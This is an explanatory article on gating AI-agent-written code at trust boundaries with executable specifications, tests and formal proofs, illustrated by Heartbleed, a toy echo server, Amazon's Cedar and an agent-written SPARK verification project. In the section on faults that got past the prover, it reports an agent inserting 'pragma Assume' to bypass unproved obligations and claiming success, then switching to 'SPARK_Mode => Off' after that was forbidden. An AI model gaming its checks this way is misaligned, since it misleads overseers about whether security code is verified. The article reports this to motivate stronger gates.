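# Deployment gates for AI-written code at trust boundaries: accepting, rejecting and escalating with executable specifications

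## What is a deployment gate for AI-written code, and why place one at a trust boundary?

A deployment gate is a check that code must pass before it enters a code base or goes into service. The familiar kind runs a project's tests on every proposed change and blocks any change that fails. A newer kind handles code from AI agents, which are language models that plan a change, edit files and run tools with little supervision. It checks the code against an executable specification, which is a statement of required behaviour that a machine can verify by running the code or by proof. The gate then accepts the code, rejects it, or escalates it to a human reviewer.

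Writing the specification takes effort, so few teams would want such a gate in front of every change. The effort is most worthwhile at a trust boundary, a place in a system where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. *CWE-501*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the non-profit organisation MITRE, describes the boundary as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data that the program treats as trustworthy on the other. Validation lets data cross safely. The entry's example is a web program that copies a user name from an incoming request into the session record before checking that the user has logged in. Any later code that relies on the session record may then treat the unchecked name as verified.

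Microsoft's *Trust boundary*, a guide to data-flow diagrams, lists firewalls, connections to outside services and administrator-only areas as examples of trust boundaries, and warns that attackers target these places most. Boundary code includes network parsers, permission checks and functions that handle secret keys, but not a routine that picks chart colours.

### Why a rare failure matters more at a boundary

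The expected damage from an ordinary bug depends largely on how often it occurs. If a billing program gets one invoice in a million wrong, the expected damage is roughly the number of invoices, times one in a million, times the cost of a wrong invoice. A firm that sends ten thousand invoices a year might reasonably leave that bug alone. At a trust boundary, the one-in-a-million factor no longer applies, because whoever sends the input also chooses it. Even if honest users would trigger a bug only once in a decade, an attacker can trigger it on the first try and then as often as they like.

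Random testing doesn't help much with this. Suppose a server correctly handles messages of every length from 0 to 65,534 but fails at 65,535, where adding one to the length wraps round to zero in sixteen-bit arithmetic. A thousand tests with lengths chosen at random from 0 to 65,535 will miss that case about 98.5% of the time, while an attacker needs only one message to trigger it.

(Rarity does buy something, because somebody has to find the failing case first. But that protection is getting thinner. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, notes that frontier AI models already discover exploitable vulnerabilities, which puts defenders with slow methods of assurance at a disadvantage.)

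Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that became public on 7 April 2014, is the textbook case. OpenSSL had a heartbeat feature for testing whether the other end of a connection is still there. One side sends a request containing a two-byte length field, a payload and some random padding, and the other side sends the payload back. OpenSSL's code never compared the stated length with the amount of data that had arrived. An attacker could send almost nothing, state a large length, and receive up to about 64 KB of whatever lay next in the server's memory, potentially including private keys. A client that stated its lengths correctly would never have triggered the flaw. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that 24–55% of encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first, and reports attempts to exploit the flaw from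 almost 700 sources, starting less than 24 hours after disclosure. The published standard, Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams's *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (February 2012), requires the receiver to silently discard any message whose stated length is too large. OpenSSL released the faulty code a month after the standard appeared, and it stayed in service for two years. The repair, by the OpenSSL developer Stephen Henson, adds up the sizes of the message's parts and discards the message if the total exceeds the size of the record that arrived.

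### A running example: the echo server

The running example is a simplified heartbeat, in which a server receives a two-byte length *n* followed by a payload. The server must return the payload if it is exactly *n* bytes long, and otherwise refuse the message.

The length *n* is sent high byte first and can be anything from 0 to 65,535. If a client sends the bytes 00 05 followed by "hello", the server returns "hello". If the client sends 00 05 followed by "hi", the server must refuse because the payload is two bytes long, not five. It must also refuse 00 02 followed by "hello". The message 00 00 with nothing after it is valid, and the correct reply is an empty payload. The server refuses a one-byte message because it doesn't contain a complete length field.

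The example leaves out the heartbeat's type byte and padding. It is also stricter, because the echo server refuses any length mismatch, whereas the heartbeat standard rules out only lengths that are too large, since padding after the payload makes some extra bytes normal. MITRE's *Improper Handling of Length Parameter Inconsistency* covers all defects in which a program mishandles a length field that disagrees with the actual length of the data.

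Here is the rule as an executable specification, in the programming language Python:

```
def echo(m):
    if len(m) >= 2 and len(m) - 2 == 256 * m[0] + m[1]:
        return m[2:]
    return REFUSE
```

Here `m` is the message, `len(m)` is its size in bytes, `256 * m[0] + m[1]` is the stated length *n*, and `m[2:]` is everything after the length field. A machine can run these four lines alongside an agent's code, feed both the same messages and report any disagreement. It can also try to prove that the two agree on every possible message.

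For a rule this small, one could almost deploy the specification itself. Real boundary code usually has to be fast, manage its own memory and fit into an existing system, often in a language like C, where a wrong length can make the program read someone else's data. These requirements make the code longer, while the rule stays about the same length.

### Accept, reject, escalate

Say an agent submits a version of the echo server that counts the bytes after the length field and compares the count with *n*. The checker proves that it agrees with the specification on every message, and the gate accepts it. Another version copies *n* bytes into the reply without counting. The gate sends it 00 05 followed by "hi", gets five bytes back where it should have got a refusal, and rejects the code, with that message as the evidence. (The server refuses messages and the gate rejects code; it's worth keeping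 the two apart.)

Now suppose the agent has rewritten the server for speed, and the proof tool times out without finding a proof or a failing message. This result gives no grounds for accepting the code or calling it wrong, so the gate escalates it.

A deployment gate needs a third outcome, escalation, for checks that do not finish. Durumeric and colleagues accidentally left out such an outcome when they built a scanner to look for Heartbleed. The scanner labelled each server "not vulnerable" unless a test showed otherwise, so it recorded a server as safe even if the test timed out. They estimated that this error caused the scanner to miss between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers. Afterwards, at least when measuring the effect of their warnings to operators, they counted a server as safe only if repeated scans agreed. A deployment gate with the same default would accept code whenever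 its checker crashed.

A gate can make two kinds of error. A false accept is defective code that the gate lets through, such as the server that fails only at *n* = 65,535 and so passes a thousand random tests that miss that value. A false reject is correct code that the gate refuses, such as a faultless echo server rejected under a policy that treats every unfinished proof as a failure.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) tolerates false rejects but not false accepts. It describes small verified programs that check the answers of solvers, which are programs that decide automatically whether a logical formula can be satisfied. A checker that rejects a correct answer reduces coverage by leaving one more question unsettled, whereas accepting a wrong answer would break the guarantee. So "not certified" doesn't imply that anything is wrong. A deployment gate can't tolerate false rejects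 quite as readily, since somebody is waiting for the code and human reviewers have limited time, but at a trust boundary a false accept is usually still worse.

### Before release and after it

A gate decides whether code can run in service, while monitoring checks running code and prompts a response when something goes wrong. *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), draft guidance on secure development from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the two separately. It suggests that an organisation's policies cover both the classes of flaw that gates check for and the responses to vulnerabilities in released software.

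An organisation needs both, but monitoring comes too late for some kinds of damage. Installing the repaired OpenSSL stopped a server from leaking memory, but if an attacker had already copied the private key, the operator also had to create a new key and replace the site's certificate. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% of the sites still vulnerable 48 hours after disclosure replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those that did kept the old private key, so the new certificate gave them no protection.

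### More code than people can review

Everything so far applies to human-written code too. The fault behind Heartbleed dates from 2011, long before coding agents, and a gate catches a human programmer's mistakes just as well. The usual safeguard has been code review, in which a programmer submits a change as a pull request and a colleague reads it before it is merged. Agents have greatly reduced the effort of writing changes, but not the effort of reading them. Agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026, according to GitHub figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

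He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured the effect inside one company. Its chief technology officer had announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%.

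The software firm had unlimited budgets for AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its numbers as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry. They also found that reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) did not become more common, which they take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That's fair for ordinary bugs but much less reassuring for boundary code, because a revert happens only after someone notices a problem, and Heartbleed was in released software for two years before anyone noticed it.

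Developers elsewhere also report trouble keeping up with code review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Among those who answered the question and had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder than before to keep up with the volume of reviews, and 22% found it easier. Oversized pull requests were more frequent than before for 60% and less frequent for 13%. These are self-reports, and only about 9% of the people invited took part, so the percentages are rough estimates.

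The evidence from public code on GitHub is more mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human pull requests. But only the developer who invoked the agent had read 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human ones. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The company studies support the claim that review falls behind the writing of code where management pushes hard for AI output, but not that human review is collapsing everywhere.

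It is less clear that agents write worse code. Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* cites research that finds AI-written code is often insecure, but *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that their pull requests in popular repositories contained suspicious security patterns no more often than human ones. The case for a gate doesn't depend on which is right, because if three times as many changes arrive with the same defect rate, there are three times as many defects, and reviewers have less time for each change.

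Philipp argues in the same work that if a machine checks the code against a specification, people need to review only the specification. For the echo server, they would read four lines of Python and leave the agent's C code to the checker, however long it is and however often the agent rewrites it.

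## How does an executable specification give a verdict on code?

To get a verdict, a machine has to compare the code with the specification. It can try a handful of messages, try millions, or prove something about every message there could be. What a verdict means depends on which of these it did, and a single faulty echo server brings out most of the differences. Here is the fault:

```
def tolerant(m):
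    if len(m) >= 2 and len(m) - 2 >= 256 * m[0] + m[1]:
        n = 256 * m[0] + m[1]
        return m[2:2 + n]
    return REFUSE
```

This code has `>=` where the specification has `==`, so it accepts extra bytes after the payload. If a client sends 00 02 followed by "hello", the server replies "he" when it should reject the message. An agent could easily make this mistake, since the real heartbeat allows padding after the payload.

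The tolerant server never reads past the end of a message, so it leaks nothing in the way OpenSSL did. The danger lies in the leftover bytes. If another program behind the server takes them for the start of a new message, the sender has slipped that message past whatever the server was supposed to check. (Request smuggling, a family of attacks on web servers, exploits this kind of disagreement about where a message ends.)

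### Example tests

The simplest checker is a list of inputs with their correct answers. The echo server's description included five. The tolerant server gets four right and fails only on 00 02 with "hello". A tester with Heartbleed in mind would certainly include a payload that is too short, but might well forget one that is too long.

In cryptography, such lists are called known-answer tests, and standards bodies publish them for many algorithms. Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* describes them as byte-exact but only for specific inputs. That limit matters less for a hash function than for a parser. A mistake in a hash function's main calculation tends to spoil nearly every output, while a parser can be right about almost every message and wrong about a few.

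A pass means that the code was right on the listed inputs. A fail gives a counterexample, an input on which the code's answer differs from the expected one. Anyone can rerun it to confirm the error or discover that the expected answer was wrong. Sometimes there is no verdict because the test hangs until a time limit stops it. The code may contain an infinite loop or the test machine may just be slow, and a timeout doesn't show which.

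### Property-based tests

A property-based test replaces the list with a general rule and a generator, a small program that produces random inputs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), a paper about Amazon's authorization engine, traces the method to QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell that appeared in 2000. By January 2024, Hypothesis, a similar library for Python, had more than 200,000 downloads a day.

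Whether tests find a fault depends on the rule they check. One sensible rule for the echo server is that a reply is never longer than the data that arrived after the length field. A server with the Heartbleed fault breaks this rule quickly, but the tolerant server satisfies it on every message, so no number of tests would find its fault. Another sensible rule is that when the test sends a valid message containing a random payload, the server returns that payload. The tolerant server satisfies this rule too, but it fails the first test of a third rule, that the server must refuse a valid message with one byte added to the end.

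When a tool such as QuickCheck tests code against a rule, a pass means only that no generated input broke the rule. If a fault doesn't break the rule, more tests won't reveal it. A fail gives a counterexample, although the rule itself may be wrong. The tool may also reach no result because it can't generate enough suitable inputs. For example, if it generates random 18-byte messages and keeps only the valid ones, it keeps about one in 65,536. QuickCheck then reports that it gave up, and a gate shouldn't count that as a pass.

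### Differential tests

A differential test runs two implementations on the same inputs and reports any disagreement. With the echo server's four-line specification as the second implementation, nobody has to think of the right rule, and the test catches the tolerant server on any message where its output differs from the specification's. The tester still has to generate such a message.

Suppose every test message has a 16-byte payload and a length field *n* drawn uniformly from 0 to 65,535. If *n* is 17 or more, both programs refuse. If *n* is 16, both return the payload. They disagree only when *n* is between 0 and 15, which is 16 values out of 65,536, so one test exposes the fault with probability 16/65,536, or 1 in 4,096. The chance that 1,000 tests expose it at least once is

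1 − (1 − 1/4,096)^1,000 ≈ 0.22

or about 22%. A gate that runs 1,000 such tests would therefore accept the faulty server nearly four times out of five. To get the chance of catching it up to 95% takes about 12,300 tests.

Running more tests stops being effective fairly soon, even for a function so small that 12,300 tests take almost no time. If a fault needs two independent coincidences, each with a chance of 1 in 4,096, it takes nearly 17 million tests on average to hit it once.

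Changing the generator is usually better. If it draws *n* from 0 to 32, then 16 of the 33 values expose the fault, so a single test finds it about half the time and ten tests all miss it about once in 760 runs. But this generator never produces a length of 65,535, the value that broke a different server in the example of sixteen-bit arithmetic. A sensible generator would draw many lengths close to the real payload size, a few at the extremes and the rest from the whole range.

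When a differential test passes, the two programs agreed on everything the generator produced, and they'd also agree if they shared a mistake. When it fails, at least one of them is wrong or the requirement is ambiguous, but the test doesn't show which. If either program hangs or crashes before giving a result, there is nothing to compare. (A crash in the agent's code may of course be a defect in its own right.)

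### Contracts and proof

No amount of testing covers every message. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, put the difference in a formula. Let *R* be the set of input-output pairs that the specification allows, and let *p* be the program. A successful proof guarantees that

for every valid input *x*, the pair (*x*, *p*(*x*)) belongs to *R*

whereas a test suite establishes this only for the inputs on its list.

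The specification for a proof is usually a contract with two parts. The precondition defines which inputs are valid, and the postcondition defines which outputs are correct for a valid input. Verus, a verifier for Rust code, marks them with the keywords `requires` and `ensures`.

A strict contract for the echo server has no precondition, so it covers any string of bytes. Its postcondition requires the result to match the four-line specification.

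The verifier works through the code with symbols in place of actual values, without running the server. Let *k* be the number of bytes after the length field. The tolerant server can refuse because the length field is incomplete, refuse because *k* is less than *n*, or reply with the first *n* bytes because *k* is at least *n*. For each path, the verifier generates a proof obligation: if the precondition holds and the code takes this path, then the postcondition holds.

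On the path that sends a reply, the strict contract permits a reply only if *k* equals *n*. The verifier therefore has to show that whenever *k* is at least *n*, the two are equal. It turns this round and asks a solver to find a violation:

```
find k and n such that
    k >= 0,  0 <= n <= 65535     (possible sizes)
    k >= n                       (the code sends a reply)
    k != n                       (the contract demands a refusal)
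```

The solver returns "satisfiable" along with values that fit, perhaps *k* = 1 and *n* = 0. These values describe a concrete message, 00 00 followed by one stray byte. The tolerant server answers it with an empty payload, so the gate can reject the code and cite the message as evidence.

Suppose the agent repairs the comparison. The third line of the query becomes `k == n` while the fourth is still `k != n`. No numbers satisfy both, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". Because the query described every way this path could violate the contract, no message can cause a violation on this path. Once the solver has returned "unsatisfiable" for every obligation, the verifier reports the code as proved.

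How can a solver rule out every possibility without trying them all? Philipp, in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, has a small example with two unknowns, *x* and *y*, each either true or false, and four conditions:

1. *x* is true or *y* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. *x* is false or *y* is false.

Suppose *x* is false. Then condition 1 requires *y* to be true, which violates condition 2, so *x* must be true. But then condition 3 requires *y* to be true, which violates condition 4. So no combination of values satisfies all four conditions. With two unknowns, one could simply try all four combinations, but with thousands of unknowns, each step of this kind can rule out a huge number of combinations at once. Solvers add rules for arithmetic, which let them immediately detect a contradiction like `k == n` and `k != n`.

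A solver's "satisfiable" answer is easier to trust than an "unsatisfiable" one. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment by putting the values back into the query, but as Philipp points out, a bare "unsatisfiable" leaves nothing to inspect, and solvers have bugs.

### A correct proof that lets the fault through

A different contract can change the verdict on the same code. Suppose the precondition is that the message is well-formed, meaning that *k* equals *n*, and the postcondition is that the server returns the payload. The solver now searches for a message in which *k* equals *n* but the first *n* bytes are not the whole payload. None exists, so the verifier reports the tolerant server as proved.

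The proof is correct, but the contract doesn't cover messages with leftover bytes. More generally, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues explain that a verifier can certify an incorrect program if the specification is too weak, and may fail to verify a correct one if the specification is too strong.

Preconditions are especially risky at a trust boundary. Inside a verified program, a precondition is safe enough because the verifier checks that every caller satisfies it. But the verifier can't check an attacker on the network, who has every reason to violate the precondition. The contract for a boundary function should therefore normally accept any bytes and state what the function does with invalid input.

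Proofs of memory safety don't catch the tolerant server either. Even without a written contract, many verifiers generate an obligation to prove that each memory access stays within the data the program has. A server that copies *n* bytes without counting how many have arrived fails this obligation when *n* is 5 and only two bytes have arrived. The tolerant server always meets it, so a gate that proves only memory safety would stop the Heartbleed fault but accept the tolerant server's fault.

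### When the prover has no answer

A prover can also stop without proving the code correct or incorrect. Its solver may run out of time, or return "unknown" because the query falls outside what it can decide. Often the code meets the specification but the proof is incomplete.

Loops are the usual reason a verifier fails to prove correct code. Suppose the echo server copies the payload one byte at a time. The verifier can't check the loop separately for every possible payload length, so it needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that after *i* passes, the first *i* bytes of the reply match the first *i* bytes of the payload. The verifier proves that the invariant holds before the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends. If the agent leaves the invariant out, the verifier may fail to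 prove the server correct even if it is.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a tool that would separate concrete counterexamples from missing invariants and from reasoning that the tool doesn't support. A gate needs much the same distinction, because only a counterexample is a reason to call the code wrong. But a verifier with a weak invariant may report a counterexample that no real run could reach, so the gate can check it by running the code on the reported input. If the code gives a wrong answer, the gate can reject it. If it doesn't, it is still unknown whether the code is correct.

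That remedy needs a specification that a machine can both run and use in proofs. Verus specifications are logical statements that don't normally run, so Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues extended a Verus feature that compiles them into ordinary Rust functions. The same specification can then serve for both tests and proofs. If the prover can't complete a proof, a gate can fall back on testing, as long as it reports that the result comes from testing, which is weaker than a proof.

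### Proof-carrying code

Finding a proof can take hours, but checking a finished one is usually quick. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) used this difference to build a gate for small programs that an untrusted source sends to the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system. The kernel publishes a safety policy. The supplier must attach a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program.

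They tried it on packet filters, which select network traffic for an application. The kernel checked each proof once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran without any safety checks and were faster than filters produced by other methods. The main practical difficulty was generating the proofs.

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes a mechanical procedure that turns the program and the policy into a single formula, the verification condition, which implies that the program is safe. The supplier computes this formula and proves it. The receiver recomputes the formula from the code that arrived and checks that the attached proof matches it. If someone tampers with the code on the way, the formula changes and the proof will almost always fail to match. If the proof still matches, the altered code is also safe.

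The scheme therefore doesn't depend on who wrote the code. Necula contrasts this with cryptographic signatures, which show that code came from a trusted person but can't rule out that the person made a mistake. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent, which a gate can treat as another untrusted supplier.

The proof covers only the policy. One of Necula's examples is a hand-written assembly function that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires the function to read only valid memory and to return an integer, so a function that always returned zero would also satisfy it.

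Thirty years later, the most similar system is in the Linux kernel, but it is still experimental. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel after a verifier checks that they are safe. The verifier approximates, for instance by tracking the range in which a value lies, so it produces false rejects. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) gives an example in which a value can only be 0 or −134, but the program has a branch for −136. Because −136 lies within the range it has calculated, the verifier follows this impossible branch, finds an error there and rejects a safe program.

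Sun proposes that the kernel send the doubtful question to an external solver. In the example, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" with a proof of 715 steps, and the kernel checks the steps and drops the branch. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel has to trust only a checker of about 5,000 lines. With this addition, the kernel could verify 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. Even the largest proofs, about 8 megabytes, took no more than about three seconds to check.

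The kernel maintainer Starovoitov (2025) replied cautiously on the mailing list about a week later, calling his message "not a review yet". He asked why the count was 512 when Sun's collection held about 1,500 compiled programs, many of which seemed to fail in similar ways. The question is fair, because 403 near-copies of a few problems would be much less impressive than 403 different ones. He also asked what gaps the proposal would close beyond its three examples. In a talk abstract for a Linux conference in October 2026, Fink still describes a kernel that finds and checks its own safety arguments. His group's alternative, in which the supplier provides the loop invariants and proof steps, is a preliminary prototype that handles a subset of eBPF programs.

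*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) extends the idea from code to actions. It proposes that an AI agent attach a short certificate to an action, showing that the action satisfies an agreed policy. The receiver can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation.

### Cedar: a proved model and tested code

Amazon's Cedar is the best-documented case of a gate that combines proofs with differential tests. It guards a trust boundary because applications use it to decide whether a given user may take a given action. Cedar evaluates policies written by the application's developers and allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does.

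The Cedar team writes each core component twice, once in Rust for production and once as a short model in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Among other things, the team has proved in Lean that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, that Cedar denies a request if no permit policy applies, and that its functions always terminate. Differential tests then compare the Rust code with the model on millions of random inputs.

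The proofs are about the model, and only tests connect the model to the code that runs. Disselkoen and colleagues had considered stronger arrangements. They explain that they could have written everything in Lean and deployed the C code it generates, but few programmers know Lean and the generated code would have been hard to debug. They could also have verified the Rust code directly, but in 2024 they judged that the tools for this weren't ready.

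By then, work on the model and its proofs had exposed 4 bugs, and differential and property-based tests had exposed 21, 10 of them by comparing the Rust code with the Lean model. The fault was not always in the Rust code. In one case, the Lean model wrongly rejected a valid internet address format. In another, the two versions measured a string's length differently because nobody had settled whether "length" meant bytes or characters, and the team eventually removed the feature.

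The team also published the bugs that its tests had missed, which are much like those in the worked example. The validator, which checks policies for errors before use, could run forever on certain inputs. Random tests had almost no chance of producing one of those inputs, and the team found the bug only when it tried to prove that the validator always terminates. Another bug was in the parser, which accepted certain malformed policies. The tests couldn't have caught this, because their generators produced only policies with correct syntax. The contract that covered only well-formed messages missed the tolerant server for much the same reason.

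A gate that measures tests only by line coverage can miss weaknesses in the generator that produces their inputs. One generator reached every line of the code it was testing, but many of its inputs only exercised error handling, and 35.5% of the conditions in its policies were simply "true" or "false". A new generator cut that share to 9.7%.

Cedar's proofs and tests serve as a release gate. The design document *Port Cedar formalization to Lean*, written when the model was still in another language, says the team used proofs "to gate the release of Cedar's core components". The Lean project's *Lean Powers Secure Software at AWS* says Amazon releases no new version unless the model, proofs and differential tests are up to date. Slides from April 2026 by the Cedar maintainer @luxas.dev put the core at 1,600 lines of Lean against 11,600 lines of Rust, with differential tests running for about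 12 hours every night.

Amazon has since extended the method to tools that analyse policies. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes one that checks whether a policy denies every request. The tool uses a solver to search for a request that the policy would allow. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the policy denies everything. Otherwise, the tool turns the solver's answer into a concrete request, such as one in which a user named Alice takes a beginners' course. Torlak has proved in Lean that both kinds of result are correct if the solver is correct. A Rust version of the analysis service runs in production, and daily differential tests check its answers against those of the Lean version.

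The tool is also designed to avoid timeouts and "unknown" results, which some conditions on Cedar's data would cause if they were stated for all users and resources at once. It states those conditions only for the items relevant to the policies in question, so a solver can in principle decide every query. On Amazon's published examples, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. Anyone designing a specification for a gate could do something similar, but they would have to give up rules that are hard for a solver to handle.

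Torlak records 158 hours of work on the models and 505 on the proofs. After that, five new analyses took less than an hour to write and only seven hours to prove.

Cedar has spread beyond Amazon's services. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after open-source infrastructure software, accepted it at the Sandbox level in October 2025, according to the foundation's *Cedar* page. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that intercepts AI agents' requests to use tools and checks each against Cedar policies.

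Two flaws published in 2026 were in the software that connects Cedar to other programs. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) records that attackers could bypass authorization in a web server add-on by manipulating a URL's query string. NVD's *CVE-2026-55772 Detail* describes a fault in the Java package that passes requests to the Rust engine. Under certain conditions, an attacker who controlled the names of some data fields could make the engine treat ordinary data as a reference to a user or resource. The engine would then apply its rules to a request that the application was not meant to send.

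## What happened when AI agents wrote security software under such checks?

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents write security software and used a prover to decide whether the code was correct. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports that the agents wrote about 76,000 lines of code, much of it at trust boundaries. The code includes cryptographic algorithms, a chat client, and implementations of TLS and SSH, the protocols that protect web traffic and remote logins.

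The agents wrote mostly in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada suited to formal proof. An agent started from a published standard or a plain-language description. It wrote tests, then contracts, then the code with its loop invariants, and ran the tests and the GNATprove verifier. When GNATprove could not prove an obligation, the agent had to work out whether the cause was a real bug, a missing contract, a weak invariant or a limit of the solver. It tried simple repairs first, such as narrowing a variable's range, before giving the solver more time.

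Proof was the strongest of the four checks. The others were known-answer tests, interoperability tests between the agents' programs and established ones such as OpenSSL and OpenSSH, and timing checks. The timing checks looked for code whose running time depends on a secret, which can leak a key even when every output is correct. A proof about outputs can't detect such leaks, so Philipp turned two timing tools into a pass-or-fail test.

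A human supervisor set the direction, reviewed specifications and watched for cheating, but wrote no code, contracts or proofs. The agents ran first on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp switched mainly to save money and noticed no change in quality.

The solvers could not prove two obligations. One concerned byte positions in ML-KEM, a key-exchange scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and the other the rearrangement of bits in the AES cipher. When a solver fails, there is little guidance on what to try next, so the agent proved both in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks an argument step by step.

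### What the agents proved

SPARK proofs come in three strengths. The weakest shows that the program never reads a variable before giving it a value. The next shows the absence of run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflow or reading outside an array. The strongest, functional correctness, shows that the code computes what its specification demands. Philipp reached that level for only part of the collection:

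| Part | Strongest proof | Lines of code | Proof obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Functional correctness for SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519; no run-time errors for the rest | 33,100 | 34,820 |
| TLS and chat client | No run-time errors | 15,000 | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness for parsing; no run-time errors for signatures | 17,300 | 2,696 |
| VPN key exchange (IKEv2) | No run-time errors | 6,700 | 2,039 |
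| SSH | No run-time errors | 3,800 | 1,190 |
| Hash map | Functional correctness | 1,800 | 5,039 |

The network protocols all stopped at the middle level, as did every post-quantum scheme. The tolerant echo server would pass at that level too.

GNATprove discharged all 49,280 obligations, but that total is a poor measure of how much the agents achieved. The hash map has about 2,800 obligations per thousand lines and SSH has about 310, since a stronger contract generates more of them. The hash map also accounts for a tenth of the total, although a person wrote both its code and its contracts. (Philipp's text counts three fully correct parts, while the paper's own table marks four: the SHA hash functions, AES, X25519 and the hash map.)

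### A cost estimate from one comparison

Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than verifying comparable code by hand. The estimate is based on FrodoKEM, another post-quantum scheme. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours, a fortieth of that. Including review and writing the agent's instructions lowers the ratio to about 20.

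Philipp calls the comparison only illustrative. An experienced developer would presumably have done better than the junior one. The figure also doesn't measure what agents save in proving functional correctness, because neither version of FrodoKEM had such a proof.

The models cost €150 in total for FrodoKEM, ML-KEM and the SSH prototype, and the work took 16 hours of supervision. The SSH prototype alone has 3,800 lines, so the models cost less than €0.04 per line. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates a much higher cost for Rust code, a few dollars per line, with wide variation between algorithms. Agents in that project wrote about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof. The two figures probably aren't comparable, since Philipp's three modules only had to be free of run-time errors.

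### Faults that got past the prover

FrodoKEM comes in several sizes. The agent's encoder always packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest size. GNATprove discharged every proof obligation, and the code passed the known-answer tests for the smallest size. The known-answer tests for the larger sizes revealed the error.

Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The specification might be better described as missing, because the proof covered only run-time errors and the encoder caused none. A contract that defined the encoding for every size could have exposed the fault, unless the agent had also misread the standard when writing the contract.

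In the SSH code, the agent swapped two inputs when deriving the session keys:

```
standard:  HASH(K || H || X || session_id)
agent:     HASH(K || X || H || session_id)
```

Here `K` is the shared secret, `H` is a hash of the opening exchange, `X` is a letter that distinguishes one key from another, and `||` joins the pieces. GNATprove again discharged every proof obligation, because no contract specified the order of the pieces. The opening exchange with OpenSSH also appeared to work, because that stage depends only on `H`. The interoperability test caught the fault when the first encrypted packet came out as nonsense. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have missed it, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

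The ML-KEM case was different because the agent tampered with the check. When it could not prove some obligations in its first version, it inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove take a statement as true without proof, and reported success. Human review caught this. Philipp added a rule against the command to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped using it but began marking pieces of code `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes them from proof.

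An outright ban on that marker would be wrong because code that interacts with the operating system needs it. Philipp therefore relies on written instructions and human review. A gate could do a little better by listing every such marker and escalating any change that adds one.

### Vero: fixed specifications and a time limit

Philipp's agents completed every module they attempted and abandoned only a brief attempt to prove P ≠ NP. But the supervisor could settle for a weaker guarantee when a stronger one looked too hard, so this isn't a success rate in the usual sense. Measuring one requires specifications that are fixed before the agent starts.

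*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 43 code repositories translated into Lean, 30 from Python and 13 from languages made for verification. People reviewed each translated specification. The repositories include parsers, certificate checking, cryptography and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). In total, there are 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. In the main test, an agent has 90 minutes per repository to write the functions and prove that they meet the specifications. In a second test, the agent receives working code and writes only the proofs.

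A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification. Proving 95 out of 100 is not enough, because the code may violate the other five.

In the main test by Ye and colleagues, the best configuration was GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, which solved 27 of the 43 repositories. At its default setting, the same model reasoned for less time and solved 2, at about a third of the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 2. The best configuration cost about $106 per solved repository, including spending on the repositories it failed to solve.

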